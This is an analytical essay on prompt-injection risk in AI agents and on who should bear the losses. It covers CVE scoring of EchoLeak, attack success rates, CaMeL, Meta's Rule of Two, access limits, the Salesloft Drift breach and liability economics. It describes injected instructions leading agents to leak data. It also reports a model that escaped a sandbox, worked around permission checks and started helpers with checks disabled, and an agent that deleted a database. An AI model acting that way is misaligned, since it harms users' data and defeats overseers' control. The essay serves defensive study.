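| The model obeyed hidden text | Getting past an inherently imperfect defence shouldn't count by itself | Probably no entry for the model |
| The framework's mail tool could write to any address by default | Insecure defaults should count, but authorities may exclude well-documented and widely known ones | An entry if the default was surprising or poorly documented |
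| The shop gave the agent a key to every record | Well-documented changes by an authorised user shouldn't count | No entry |
| The shop combined the parts in its own agent | Products that were never publicly available shouldn't get entries | No entry for the combination |

The model row is the least certain because its rule concerns detection and techniques that make attacks harder, which only roughly describes training a model to resist injection. A supplier could also decide that its product has a vulnerability, and other authorities should then agree.

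It makes sense to leave out the shop's key, because CVE entries are for problems that many customers share, and this key concerns one shop. But as a result, the catalogue mostly contains makers' flaws and hardly ever excessive access. Anyone who counts CVE entries to find the sources of danger in agents will underestimate how much comes from permissions.

The CVE Program also lets authorities treat an old design as a new vulnerability when circumstances change, as happened when faster computers made some encryption methods insecure. The same reasoning could apply to a tool that trusts its configuration file, now that coding agents can edit the file.

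### What the EchoLeak entry records

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. An outsider's email could lead Copilot to gather other company information and leak it without anyone clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it the first real-world exploit of this kind in a production system. "Real-world" refers to the product, since *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says Microsoft fixed its service and reported no known attacks on customers.

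That analysis breaks EchoLeak into four parts: the email, Copilot's access to company content, its tendency to follow instructions in text it retrieves, and a way to send data out. The official entry, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes only "Ai command injection in M365 Copilot" that lets an attacker disclose information. It lists one affected product and classes the flaw under a general category for injection. The entry reflects Copilot's access to company data only indirectly, through the impact ratings.

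A single entry makes sense because the CVE Program tells authorities to treat interdependent conditions as one vulnerability. It also did little to shift responsibility here, because Microsoft ran the assistant, its access to company content and the outgoing route. When an agent is built from several companies' parts, naming one part as the flaw would often assign responsibility to one company.

Microsoft and the NVD both scored EchoLeak under version 3.1. They agreed on how easy the attack was but not on what it harmed.

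| Metric | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Availability | None | None |
| Base score | 9.3 (critical) | 7.5 (high) |

Most of the gap comes from Scope, and the rest from Microsoft's integrity rating. Under the version 3.1 formula, changing Scope alone would raise the NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6. The raters disagreed about the same boundary that causes trouble with the shop's database. FIRST's rule on shared credentials, in place since version 3.1, arguably supports the NVD's rating, because Copilot already had access to the data. Microsoft could answer that mail and documents are separate services with their own permissions. Version 4.0 would make both raters show which system they thought the attack had harmed, but they could still disagree.

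GCVE also shows a VEX statement from Red Hat, the Linux company, that lists a product as "known not affected". That was easy to determine because the flaw existed only in Microsoft's hosted service. For Copilot's customers, the amount at risk depended on what the assistant could read. A company that had given Copilot access to its whole archive could lose far more than one that had given it access to a single folder, but the entry gives both the same score.

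### Adapting the records to AI

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against listing models in the CVE catalogue, because CVE entries exist to track separate, fixable weaknesses and susceptibility to hostile prompts is a property of models in general. An entry for one model's susceptibility would give customers no fix to install. NVIDIA compares the model to a database that runs a malicious query as designed because an application failed to check it. It allows one exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training, since people can identify and replace that specific file.

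NVIDIA is right that a catalogue entry for every model would be of little use. However, its comparison with databases leaves out an important difference. An application's developer can reliably prevent SQL injection but not prompt injection. NVIDIA also makes models, so this position serves its interests. If only applications get entries, the catalogue will show their developers repeatedly patching around a weakness that originates in the model, which will have no entry.

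The official name for this weakness has the same problem. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists the weakness as its own class, which 19 entries cite, though EchoLeak's does not. The class's short definition attributes the flaw to how a product constructs its prompts. The longer description, in CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, adds that the model often cannot identify malicious instructions. A developer could therefore reasonably ask what a properly constructed prompt would look like.

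The CVE Program's AI working group surveyed members about which cases deserve a CVE entry and got "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025). By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook covering prompt injection and other problems. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record its view, close to NVIDIA's, that most issues arise in applications rather than in the models.

The CVE Program's July forum (2026) was mainly about the large number of flaws that AI tools now find in ordinary software, but some of the complaints apply to agents. Daniel Larson of CISA said it can be unclear who should assign entries for flaws in dependencies and abandoned projects. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys wanted records to show how weaknesses combine into an attack. CVSS lets analysts score a chain of vulnerabilities by taking the easiest way in and the worst damage. But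 an excessive permission generally isn't a vulnerability under the CVE rules, so the chain wouldn't include it. Participants reached no clear consensus on how far the programme should change.

The programme has also designed a six-month pilot for AI companies that find flaws in other people's products. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a company shouldn't assign an entry if strangers could reach the flaw only in a set-up that is unsupported or has little real-world relevance. This makes a flaw's likely consequences part of the decision whether to record it. The rule would spare maintainers many far-fetched reports, but people sometimes run software in unsupported set-ups, as the copies of LangFlow on the public internet showed.

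Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, rated 56 attacks on language models with CVSS and three other methods, and the scores barely varied between types of attack. The ratings relied on assessments from language models, which may explain some of the similarity. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) identifies a more specific cause. CVSS 3.1 cannot represent an agent and its tools calling each other in a loop, for example, so raters must use rough substitutes that make different attacks look alike. The paper considers version 4.0 better suited to such systems.

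Even version 4.0 barely reflects a model provider's partial progress. Its measure of attack complexity does not count how many attempts an attacker needs. Another metric covers attacks that may take several tries, but it has only two values. If a provider's training cut the success rate of hidden instructions from 50% to 2%, that would be a large improvement for the shop, but the base score might not change.

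OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing a scoring system for AI agents. The system combines a CVSS 4.0 baseline with ten "risk amplification factors". Version 0.8 came out in March (Huang, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 2026). FIRST allows such extensions as long as they leave the existing metrics unchanged and keep the score between 0 and 10.

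A deployer deciding what to fix first may well prefer one number that takes the whole agent into account. That number is less helpful for deciding who should answer for a loss, since it could rise because a maker's flaw is worse or because a deployer has given the agent more freedom. People would need the separate ratings behind the total to tell which happened, and FIRST already requires anyone publishing a CVSS score to provide them.

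## Whether risk falls more by repairing components or by limiting their access

A shop that wants to protect its customer list can use a model that is harder to fool, which makes a takeover less likely, or give the agent access to fewer records, which reduces the damage a takeover can do. Supporters of the maker argument expect better components to reduce risk more than limiting access does, and supporters of the access argument expect the opposite. Tests can settle part of this disagreement, although resistance to prompt injection is much easier to measure than unnecessary access.

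### How often prompt injection still works

Model providers test new models against prompt injection and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. VentureBeat reviewed Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Digital Applied (2026) reviewed the June card for Claude Fable 5. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the injected text in response to earlier failures.

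| Model | Setting | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding, no extra safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
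| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

The success of attacks depended heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt in a confined coding task, but more than one in six first attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. The true success rate in the coding task may still be above zero. If 200 independent attempts all fail, the rate could be as high as about 1.5%, by the usual rule of thumb for 95% confidence.

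Repeated attempts helped the attacker, but less than they would have if each had an independent 17.8% chance of success. At that rate, about 86% of attacks would succeed within ten tries. In the test, only 78.6% had succeeded after 200. Some scenarios must have resisted almost every attempt while others failed within a few, and a deployer can't easily tell which kind its own agent resembles.

Fable 5's rate on coding attacks was about a fifth of Opus 4.8's, which is real progress. But results are comparable only when they come from the same test. Opus 4.8 looks worse than the older Opus 4.6 in the table, probably because the tests differed.

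The autumn releases continued the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes it as the company's most robust model yet on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Indirect injections arrive in material the agent reads, like the email to the shop. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test the company reports, though it is also more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 also improved. Haiku is a cheap model for quick, repetitive work, so a shop might choose it for answering emails.

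OpenAI's results show a similar weakness. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI measured 99.99% robustness to direct injection in October, but 97.13% to indirect injection, which means roughly one indirect attack in 35 worked on that test.

Newer models don't improve on every measure. Anthropic said in its June system card that Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on coding and computer-use safety tests, and achieved the best result so far on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concluded that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic had reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Both accounts can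 be accurate, because a model that scores between two predecessors is worse than one of them.

A harder problem for all of these figures is that real attackers aren't limited to the attacks in a benchmark. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences, most of which had let almost no attacks through in their original evaluations. When the researchers tailored new attacks to each defence, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. A low success rate for known attacks is therefore fairly weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who studies it first.

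### Whether anyone can finish the repair

Most of the figures above are newer than the December 2025 article in which David C of the National Cyber Security Centre predicted that nobody may ever fully prevent prompt injection. They show that attacks can become much less likely to succeed, which supports the maker argument but doesn't contradict the prediction.

David C concludes from this that buyers should be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and that filters for known bad phrases are weak because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology for it.

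The history of SQL injection also suggests that a repair can take a long time to reduce risk. Security researchers described the attack in the 1990s, and by David C's account it peaked around 2010, when few database-backed websites were protected against it. Although a complete fix was available, a decade of breaches passed before better defaults made the attack rare.

However, repair covers more than resistance to injection. Most of the harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues collected involved no attacker. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it has been given. This claim rests on Anthropic's own tests, but if it holds in customers' systems, the improvement could prevent more of the harm that people report than better resistance to injection would.

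### What a smaller key changes

The two approaches are easiest to compare on a single attack. If an attack either fails or exposes everything the agent can send out, the average loss is

*records lost per attack = chance that the attack works × records the agent can send out*

The success rates in this table are invented. The record counts are those of the shop's wide and narrow set-ups.

| Key | One attack in 5 works | One attack in 250 works |
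|---|---|---|
| Opens 50,000 records | 10,000 records | 200 records |
| Opens one record | 0.2 records | 0.004 records |

Making the model fifty times more resistant, a much bigger step than the fivefold one from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, cuts the average loss from 10,000 records to 200. Narrowing the key's access cuts it to 0.2 records, even with the weaker model. Greater resistance also leaves the worst case unchanged, because with the wide key a single successful attack still exposes all 50,000 records.

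This is a strong argument for limiting access, but it depends on the agent's job. The shop's agent needs only one record at a time. An agent that looks for patterns in complaints about a courier has to read thousands of records, so its access can't be kept that narrow, and the model's resistance matters much more. The deployer can still restrict where that agent sends its results.

A limit also works even if no one knows why the agent went wrong. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository (a store of source code). The repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The repository's rules block both changes, and the agent is allowed to propose a fix but not to merge it into the main code. The agent might still waste time or propose something harmful, but the damage doesn't reach the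 live product.

David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A stranger who emails the shop can't ask the database for the customer list, so under this rule an agent reading the stranger's email couldn't either. The rule leads more or less directly to the narrow set-up.

Access limits are software too, and capable models can find the gaps in them. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside tester saw the model exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated this low severity. Its monitoring of internal use also caught rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it started helper agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs,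 and in each one the model was trying to finish the user's task.

Where a limit runs matters because an agent may be able to change a check in its own framework, on a machine it controls, but would find it much harder to change one inside the database host's service.

### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the email

Some designs try to keep the agent's wide access while preventing outsiders from directing it. The best known is CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL uses two models and controls what each can read and do, on the assumption that text could fool either one.

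In the shop, it would work like this:

1. A *privileged* model receives the shop's instruction to answer a customer's question, but never sees the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds the order number, looks up the order, drafts an answer and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.
3. When the program needs the order number, a *quarantined* model reads the email and returns the number in a fixed format. This model has no tools.
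4. The interpreter labels every piece of data with its source and with who may see it. It carries the labels along when the program combines or copies data.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares the labels with the shop's policies. One policy might allow an order's details to go only to the customer who placed the order. If a step breaks a policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks a person.

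The white text in the email can't add a step that copies the customer list, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing that text. But it could cause the quarantined model to return somebody else's order number. The program would then look up the wrong order and try to send it to the attacker. CaMeL also needs the labels and policies because setting the plan in advance doesn't prevent this.

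CaMeL's interpreter labels each piece of data with its source, so a stranger can't use text to exercise the shop's authority unnoticed. These labels serve much the same purpose as Hardy's capabilities.

The researchers tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated workplaces, bank accounts, travel bookings and chat channels. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, up from 67% in the first version of the paper. An agent with no defence completed 84%, so CaMeL completed about a twelfth fewer tasks. CaMeL also uses more computation, because it runs two models and sometimes has to rewrite a failed program.

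CaMeL's guarantee is stronger than a low attack success rate in a test, since it doesn't depend on which words the attacker chooses. It does depend on the interpreter having no bugs and on someone writing the right policies. A deployer whose policy allows any order to go to any address gains very little. If the policies are too strict, people get so many approval requests that they may stop reading them. CaMeL also can't prevent an outsider's text from making a summary false, because a false summary breaks no policy if it goes only where the policies allow.

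In the tasks it can no longer complete, the next step often depends on a document's contents. If the shop told its agent to read each email and do whatever the customer reasonably asked, the privileged model could not write the whole program in advance. Many companies buy agents for this kind of flexibility.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, several of whom had worked on CaMeL, later explored that trade-off further in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), which describes six designs for different jobs. In the strictest, the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. The researchers doubted that general-purpose agents built on current models could offer reliable guarantees, so they focused on agents with narrower jobs.

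*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the idea to agents that work by looking at a screen. A planner writes out the whole task beforehand, with a branch for each situation that might arise. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of computer tasks, a much larger loss than on AgentDojo. An attacker could also change what appeared on the screen to push the agent onto a wrong branch of the plan, and stopping this required further defences.

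### Meta's Rule of Two

CaMeL asks deployers to adopt a new design. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) asks them only to check a list. During any one session, an agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

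An agent that needs all three should have its actions approved by a person or checked in some other reliable way. Meta adapted the idea from a rule for the Chromium web browser and from Willison's warning about the "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

The shop's wide set-up has all three properties. The shop could remove A by letting the agent read only messages from its own staff, B by disconnecting the customer database, or C by having the agent write drafts that an employee sends. Each change stops a hidden instruction from carrying out the whole theft on its own, but also removes much of what the shop wanted. An agent that can't read customers' emails can't answer them, and one that can't see orders can only give general advice.

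The rule treats each property as either present or absent, which makes it easy to apply but means it ignores differences of degree. On a strict reading, the narrow set-up fails the rule as badly as the wide one, because the agent still reads a stranger's email, opens a private record and sends a reply. Yet its worst outcome is that one customer gets the contents of one record. The deployer has to judge whether a customer's own record is sensitive in relation to that customer, and a sensible shop might decide that it isn't.

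The rule can also be too lenient. Willison pointed out that an agent with only A and C can do harm, since an outsider may be able to make it change something important even if it reads nothing private. The rule also permits B and C together. The PocketOS agent apparently had only those two, since neither Crane nor Railway mentions any outsider's text, and it still deleted the database. Meta says that the rule addresses the most serious results of prompt injection and doesn't replace least privilege or protect against an agent's own mistakes.

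Meta offered the rule as design guidance, with worked examples but no measured results, so there is no figure to compare with CaMeL's 77%. How many tasks the rule excludes depends on how often a deployer's jobs need all three properties, and customer service jobs nearly always do.

### How much access agents hold

Whether limiting agents' access would help in practice depends on how much unnecessary access they have now, and some start with a great deal. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, uses OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to messaging, memory and tools. When installed on a personal machine, OpenClaw can by default use all the files, credentials and services there, though few everyday tasks need all of them.

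The researchers instead put each agent on its own virtual machine, which also let them grant narrower access, such as permission to read a calendar but not change it. They restricted the agents very little inside those machines, and even let them edit their own operating instructions. The failures included disclosures of sensitive information and a partial system takeover, but the separate machines kept the agents away from the researchers' personal computers. These case studies were chosen to find failures, so they can't show how many deployed agents have such broad access.

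*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) analysed the code of 2,562 applications that use the Model Context Protocol to see which kinds of system function each could call. It found network functions in 1,438 of them (about 56%) and functions for controlling system resources in 1,237 (about 48%). These counts measure the applications' reach but don't show how much of it was unnecessary, since some applications, such as web search tools, need the network.

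Measuring excess access requires comparing what a program may do with what its job requires. In *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Felt, Chin, Hanna and colleagues compared the permissions that 940 Android apps requested with the functions the apps called, and found that about a third requested more than they used. Many developers seemed to be trying to follow least privilege, but the documentation didn't make clear which permissions they needed.

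This comparison is harder to make for agents. A phone app's code contains a fixed set of calls, so a program can list them. An agent may need one record today and forty tomorrow, and the deployer has to choose its permissions before knowing which. The easiest choice is to grant enough access for the largest task and leave that access in place. Neither the experiment with OpenClaw nor the MCP study compares the access working agents have with what their tasks need, so the average excess remains unclear.

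OpenAI's guide suggests granting access for each task separately. When a person gives an agent a job, the system issues a token that records the purpose and its limits. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each good for one resource and one kind of action. If the job later requires more sensitive access, the agent has to get a new grant. OpenAI also wants credentials kept out of the text the model reads, so that a misled model can't reveal them.

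This works only if the resource owner offers permissions that narrow. Some do, but unevenly.

| Service | A narrow option | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL, a widely used database | Row-level security can limit a login to rows that meet a condition | The deployer has to switch it on and write the condition |
| Google Drive | An app can have access only to files it created or that the user opens with it | Apps can also ask for the whole drive |
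| Gmail | An app can have permission to send mail but not read it | It can write to any address |
| GitHub | A fine-grained token covers chosen repositories and kinds of action | An older type of token can cover every repository its owner can use |

The shop could therefore build the narrow key itself if its customer table were in PostgreSQL and its host allowed row-level rules. Gmail's permissions alone would not provide the narrow mail tool, so the shop would need software between the agent and Gmail to set the recipient. PocketOS had a similar problem, because Railway's ordinary tokens could limit an agent to one environment but could not limit it to only changing domains.

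People don't always use a narrow option when they have one. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that text in a public GitHub issue, a page for reporting bugs, could lead an agent to reveal information from its user's private repositories. A token restricted to the public repository would have prevented the leak, and GitHub already offered one, but the user had chosen or kept a broader token. The argument for limiting access is strongest in this case. For Gmail's recipients and Railway's domains, the resource owner had not given the deployer a simple choice.

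### The Salesloft Drift breach

The Salesloft breach in August 2025 allows a comparison between real companies facing the same attacker, which experiments rarely provide. Salesloft sells sales software and owns Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept customer records. For each of them, Drift held an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service act inside another without a password.

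Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that thieves used stolen Drift tokens to export data from Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves then searched the data for more credentials, including keys to AWS and Snowflake. Google's researchers estimated that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations.

Salesloft later reported, based on Mandiant's investigation, that an intruder had access to its GitHub account between March and June, then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens there. Salesforce said the thefts did not result from a vulnerability in its own platform. As with Snowflake, the service that held the data had accepted stolen but valid credentials.

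Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, was among the companies that lost data. Between 12 and 17 August, the thieves took the text of its customer support cases. Customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into such messages, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data. It replaced them and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Cloudflare told customers it was "responsible for the choice of tools we use" and apologised, although it had not caused the break-in at Salesloft.

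Okta, which sells sign-in software, also used Drift. It reported that someone tried to use a stolen Drift token to access its Salesforce account and failed. Okta said the most important reason was that it accepted Drift's connection only from approved internet addresses.

That detail makes the comparison more useful than a list of which companies lost data and which didn't, because a company that kept its data might simply not have interested the attacker. At Okta, the attacker tried to use a working token, and the restriction stopped them. Salesloft's security had failed for both companies, but Okta kept its data because it had limited the token.

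The comparison still has weaknesses. Nobody assigned the restrictions at random, and a company that sells identity software probably takes more care with its accounts in other ways too. The account of Okta's success also comes from Okta, which has a commercial interest in it. Estimating how much difference the restriction usually made would require a survey of all the customers, including those whose restrictions failed. Nor could every customer have copied Okta, since an address list works only if the supplier connects from known, stable addresses and the resource owner lets customers enforce the list.

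Better security at Salesloft would have protected every customer, including those who had never heard of address restrictions. Likewise, when Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, they shut the thieves out of every affected Salesforce account without each customer having to act. But the thieves had already been active for twelve days, whereas Okta's limit was in place before they started.

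The breach is also evidence about only one kind of limit. Okta's rule restricted where a token would work, but not what it could open. That is a good defence against theft, because a thief usually connects from somewhere else. It would not have helped if an outsider had misled Drift's own chatbot into requesting the records, since the request would have come from an approved address. A similar rule would not protect the shop against the white text in the email, because the shop's agent already queries the database from the expected location. For that, the shop needs a limit on which records the key opens.

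## Which division gives each party a reason to take care

Repairing components and limiting their access both cost money, and a company has little reason to pay for either if someone else bears the losses it would prevent. Economists who study liability therefore care more about which rule would lead everyone to spend sensibly on preventing breaches than about who deserves to pay for one that has already happened.

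They start from an average like the one for the shop's records, but in money and over a year:

*expected yearly loss = chance of a compromise in a year × damage if it happens*

Because the two numbers multiply, a vendor's repair is worth less once deployers have limited access, and limits are worth less after a repair.

### A thousand deployers

Suppose 1,000 companies deploy agents that use one vendor's component. Each company has a 2% chance per year of a compromise that costs it $10 million. The vendor can halve that chance by spending $20 million a year on repair. Each company can spend $50,000 a year on limits that cut the damage from a compromise to $1 million. These figures are made up to show how the choices interact.

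| Precautions | Yearly spending | Expected yearly losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | 1,000 × 2% × $10m = $200m | $200m |
| Repair alone | $20m | 1,000 × 1% × $10m = $100m | $120m |
| Limits alone | 1,000 × $50,000 = $50m | 1,000 × 2% × $1m = $20m | $70m |
| Both | $70m | 1,000 × 1% × $1m = $10m | $80m |

Limits alone are the best choice here. The repair would prevent $100 million of losses if nobody applied limits, but only $10 million if everybody did, which is half the repair's cost.

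Now suppose a fifth of the deployers never apply limits, whatever the incentive.

| Yearly cost | Without the repair | With the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The repair | None | $20m |
| Limits at 800 companies | $40m | $40m |
| Losses at those 800 companies | $16m | $8m |
| Losses at the other 200 | $40m | $20m |
| Total | $96m | $88m |

The repair is now worth making, mostly because of the 200 companies without limits. With these figures, it's worth making whenever more than one deployer in nine has no limits. The research on agents' permissions doesn't yet show whether the real share is that high.

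### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should generally fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. He wanted to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. In the example, that total is $70 million if only the deployers act, by setting limits, and $120 million if only the vendor acts, by making the repair. The deployers are therefore the cheapest cost avoiders, even though the repair costs less than half as much as the limits and, alone, prevents more harm per dollar ($5, against $3.60).

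Making one party liable works best when one precaution is enough. Feldman and Frost's *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort Liability Rules* analyses a case in which care by any one party prevents the accident, so a second precaution would be a waste. With agents, neither repairing flaws nor limiting what the agent can reach removes the risk, so it may be worth giving both sides a reason to take care. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell to make this argument about the chain of companies behind an agent. If several parties can each reduce the harm, a rule that leaves one of them with nothing to lose gives that party a reason to spend too little on precautions.

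### What each rule would lead companies to do

Strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence is meant to motivate both sides to take care. The maker pays for every loss, except that a careless victim gets nothing. The economist John Prather Brown analysed this rule in 1973, and Shavell later developed the theory. In *Attack-Prevention and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, Lam (2016) summarises why the rule works. The maker takes care because it pays for careful customers' losses, and customers take care because they would otherwise bear their own.

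The table applies Brown's rule and four others to the 1,000 deployers, on the assumption that companies respond only to money and that courts can tell who applied limits.

| Rule | Response if every deployer follows its incentives | Total | Total if a fifth never apply limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers bear all losses | Limits, no repair | $70m | $96m |
| Vendor compensates every loss | Repair, no limits | $120m | $120m |
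| Vendor compensates only deployers that applied limits (Brown's rule) | Limits, no repair | $70m | $96m |
| Vendor compensates only if it skipped a worthwhile repair (negligence) | Limits, no repair | $70m | $88m |
| Vendor pays the state a fine equal to the losses, and deployers get nothing | Limits, no repair | $70m | $88m |

Compensating every loss is the most expensive rule, because a deployer that gets all its money back has no reason to spend $50,000 on limits. Brown's rule gives the deployer a reason to, because without limits it would face an expected loss of $200,000 a year and have no claim against the vendor.

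But Brown's rule gives the vendor too little reason to fix the flaw when a fifth of deployers don't respond. Those 200 companies, which would gain most from the repair, lose their claims, so the vendor owes only the $16 million lost by the other 800. The repair would save the vendor $8 million and cost it $20 million, so the vendor doesn't make it.

Negligence works better because the vendor would owe all $56 million of losses if it skipped a repair that was worth making. If the vendor could plead the deployers' carelessness, it would again owe only $16 million and would rather pay that than spend $20 million on the repair. An article in Lawfare argues that existing negligence and product-liability rules could handle AI agents with targeted adjustments, and the example gives that some support. However, the court could judge whether the repair was worthwhile only if it knew how many deployers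 go without limits.

A fixed split of every loss can't produce the best result here. With a fifth of deployers going without limits, the vendor would make the repair only if it bore more than 71% of the losses. After the repair, the other deployers would keep paying for limits only if they bore more than 55% of their own losses. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so the law would have to require the repair directly and leave most of the remaining loss with deployers.

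### August and Tunca on software patches

The closest economic models predate AI agents. August and Tunca's *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (2011) studies a vendor whose customers decide whether to install its patches. Installing a patch costs money, and each customer that skips it raises the risk for the others. Patches can't help against zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before the vendor has released a fix.

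August and Tunca compare three policies. Under loss liability, the vendor pays some or all of its customers' losses from zero-day attacks. Under patch liability, the vendor pays towards the cost of installing patches. Under the third policy, the government sets a minimum security standard.

Loss liability does not improve welfare in the short run, when the software is already written. In the long run, when the vendor can also invest in safer code, the best policy depends on how common zero-day attacks are. If they are rare enough, a standard can be better than either kind of liability. If they are common and patches aren't too expensive to install, the best policy is for the vendor to pay part of the installation cost.

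*A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, a short summary of this work, explains why loss liability performs so poorly. A vendor that must pay for losses tends to raise its price, so fewer people use the software. Society can lose more from the reduced use than it gains from any improvement in safety. The example of 1,000 deployers leaves this out because the number of customers stays the same under every rule.

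The summary suggests that vendors could give a discount to customers who agree to patch. An agent vendor could likewise offer a discount to deployers that use narrow keys. A vendor that owed full compensation would gain by doing so, because paying for every deployer's limits would cost it $70 million, including the remaining losses, while the repair alone would leave it paying $120 million. But it would need a way to check that the limits were in place.

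An unpatched machine can help an attack spread, while a shop's broad key mostly endangers the shop and its own customers. A broad key still poses some risk to others, as in the Drift breach, where the thieves searched stolen data for more credentials.

In later work, August, Dao and Kim consider charging different prices for control over patching. Customers who give up that control get every patch automatically, and a bad patch sometimes crashes their machines. A database host could similarly make narrow permissions the default and charge extra for broad ones.

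### Lam on prevention and damage control

Lam's provider can spend money to make attacks less likely or to try to find bugs before hackers do. Lam calls the bug-hunting "damage control", but it differs from limiting access. When the provider announces a bug, customers can protect themselves, for example by patching, which costs some of them more than others. Their precautions are closer to a deployer's limits on access.

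In Lam's model, a provider fined an amount equal to all its customers' losses still spends too much on finding bugs and too little on preventing attacks. Each bug it announces leads some customers to pay for precautions, which lowers the provider's fine at their expense. The fine worked in the example of 1,000 deployers because the vendor could not change what deployers spent on limits.

If the provider must instead reimburse customers in full, the error reverses. Customers have no reason to protect themselves, so finding bugs does less good, and the provider spends too little on finding them and too much on prevention.

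Lam's remedy is a required standard for prevention combined with partial liability. When the provider pays a fine, its share of customers' losses should be

*share = 1 − (average cost of the precautions customers take ÷ expected damage that a precaution prevents)*

Suppose a precaution prevents $100 of expected damage. Customers will take it if it costs them less than $100. If their costs are spread evenly between zero and $100, the average is $50, and the provider should bear half the losses. Lam also shows that without the standard, no share of liability can get both kinds of spending right. This differs from the economist Hal Varian's earlier conclusion, which Lam cites, that all liability should go to whoever can best manage the risk.

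The remedy depends on regulators being able to judge prevention. Lam thinks they can do this by testing a product against known vulnerabilities. That is less convincing for prompt injection, where passing known tests is weak evidence of security. Lam also leaves out prices, so the provider in the model can't respond to liability by selling to fewer people, which is August and Tunca's main concern.

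### Newer models of AI liability

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) compares holding an AI system's developer liable with holding its operator liable, such as a doctor or engineer who relies on its advice. The operator can pay to double-check the advice. The developer can pay to make the system more accurate, but buyers can't see how much it has spent.

If the operator is liable, it checks the AI's advice as much as it should. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because buyers can't see it and so won't pay more for it. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the operator may check too little because the developer will pay for mistakes. De Chiara and colleagues favour operator liability only when getting people to check is critical. Developer liability becomes the better rule as AI becomes accurate enough to make checking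 unnecessary, so the right division may change over time.

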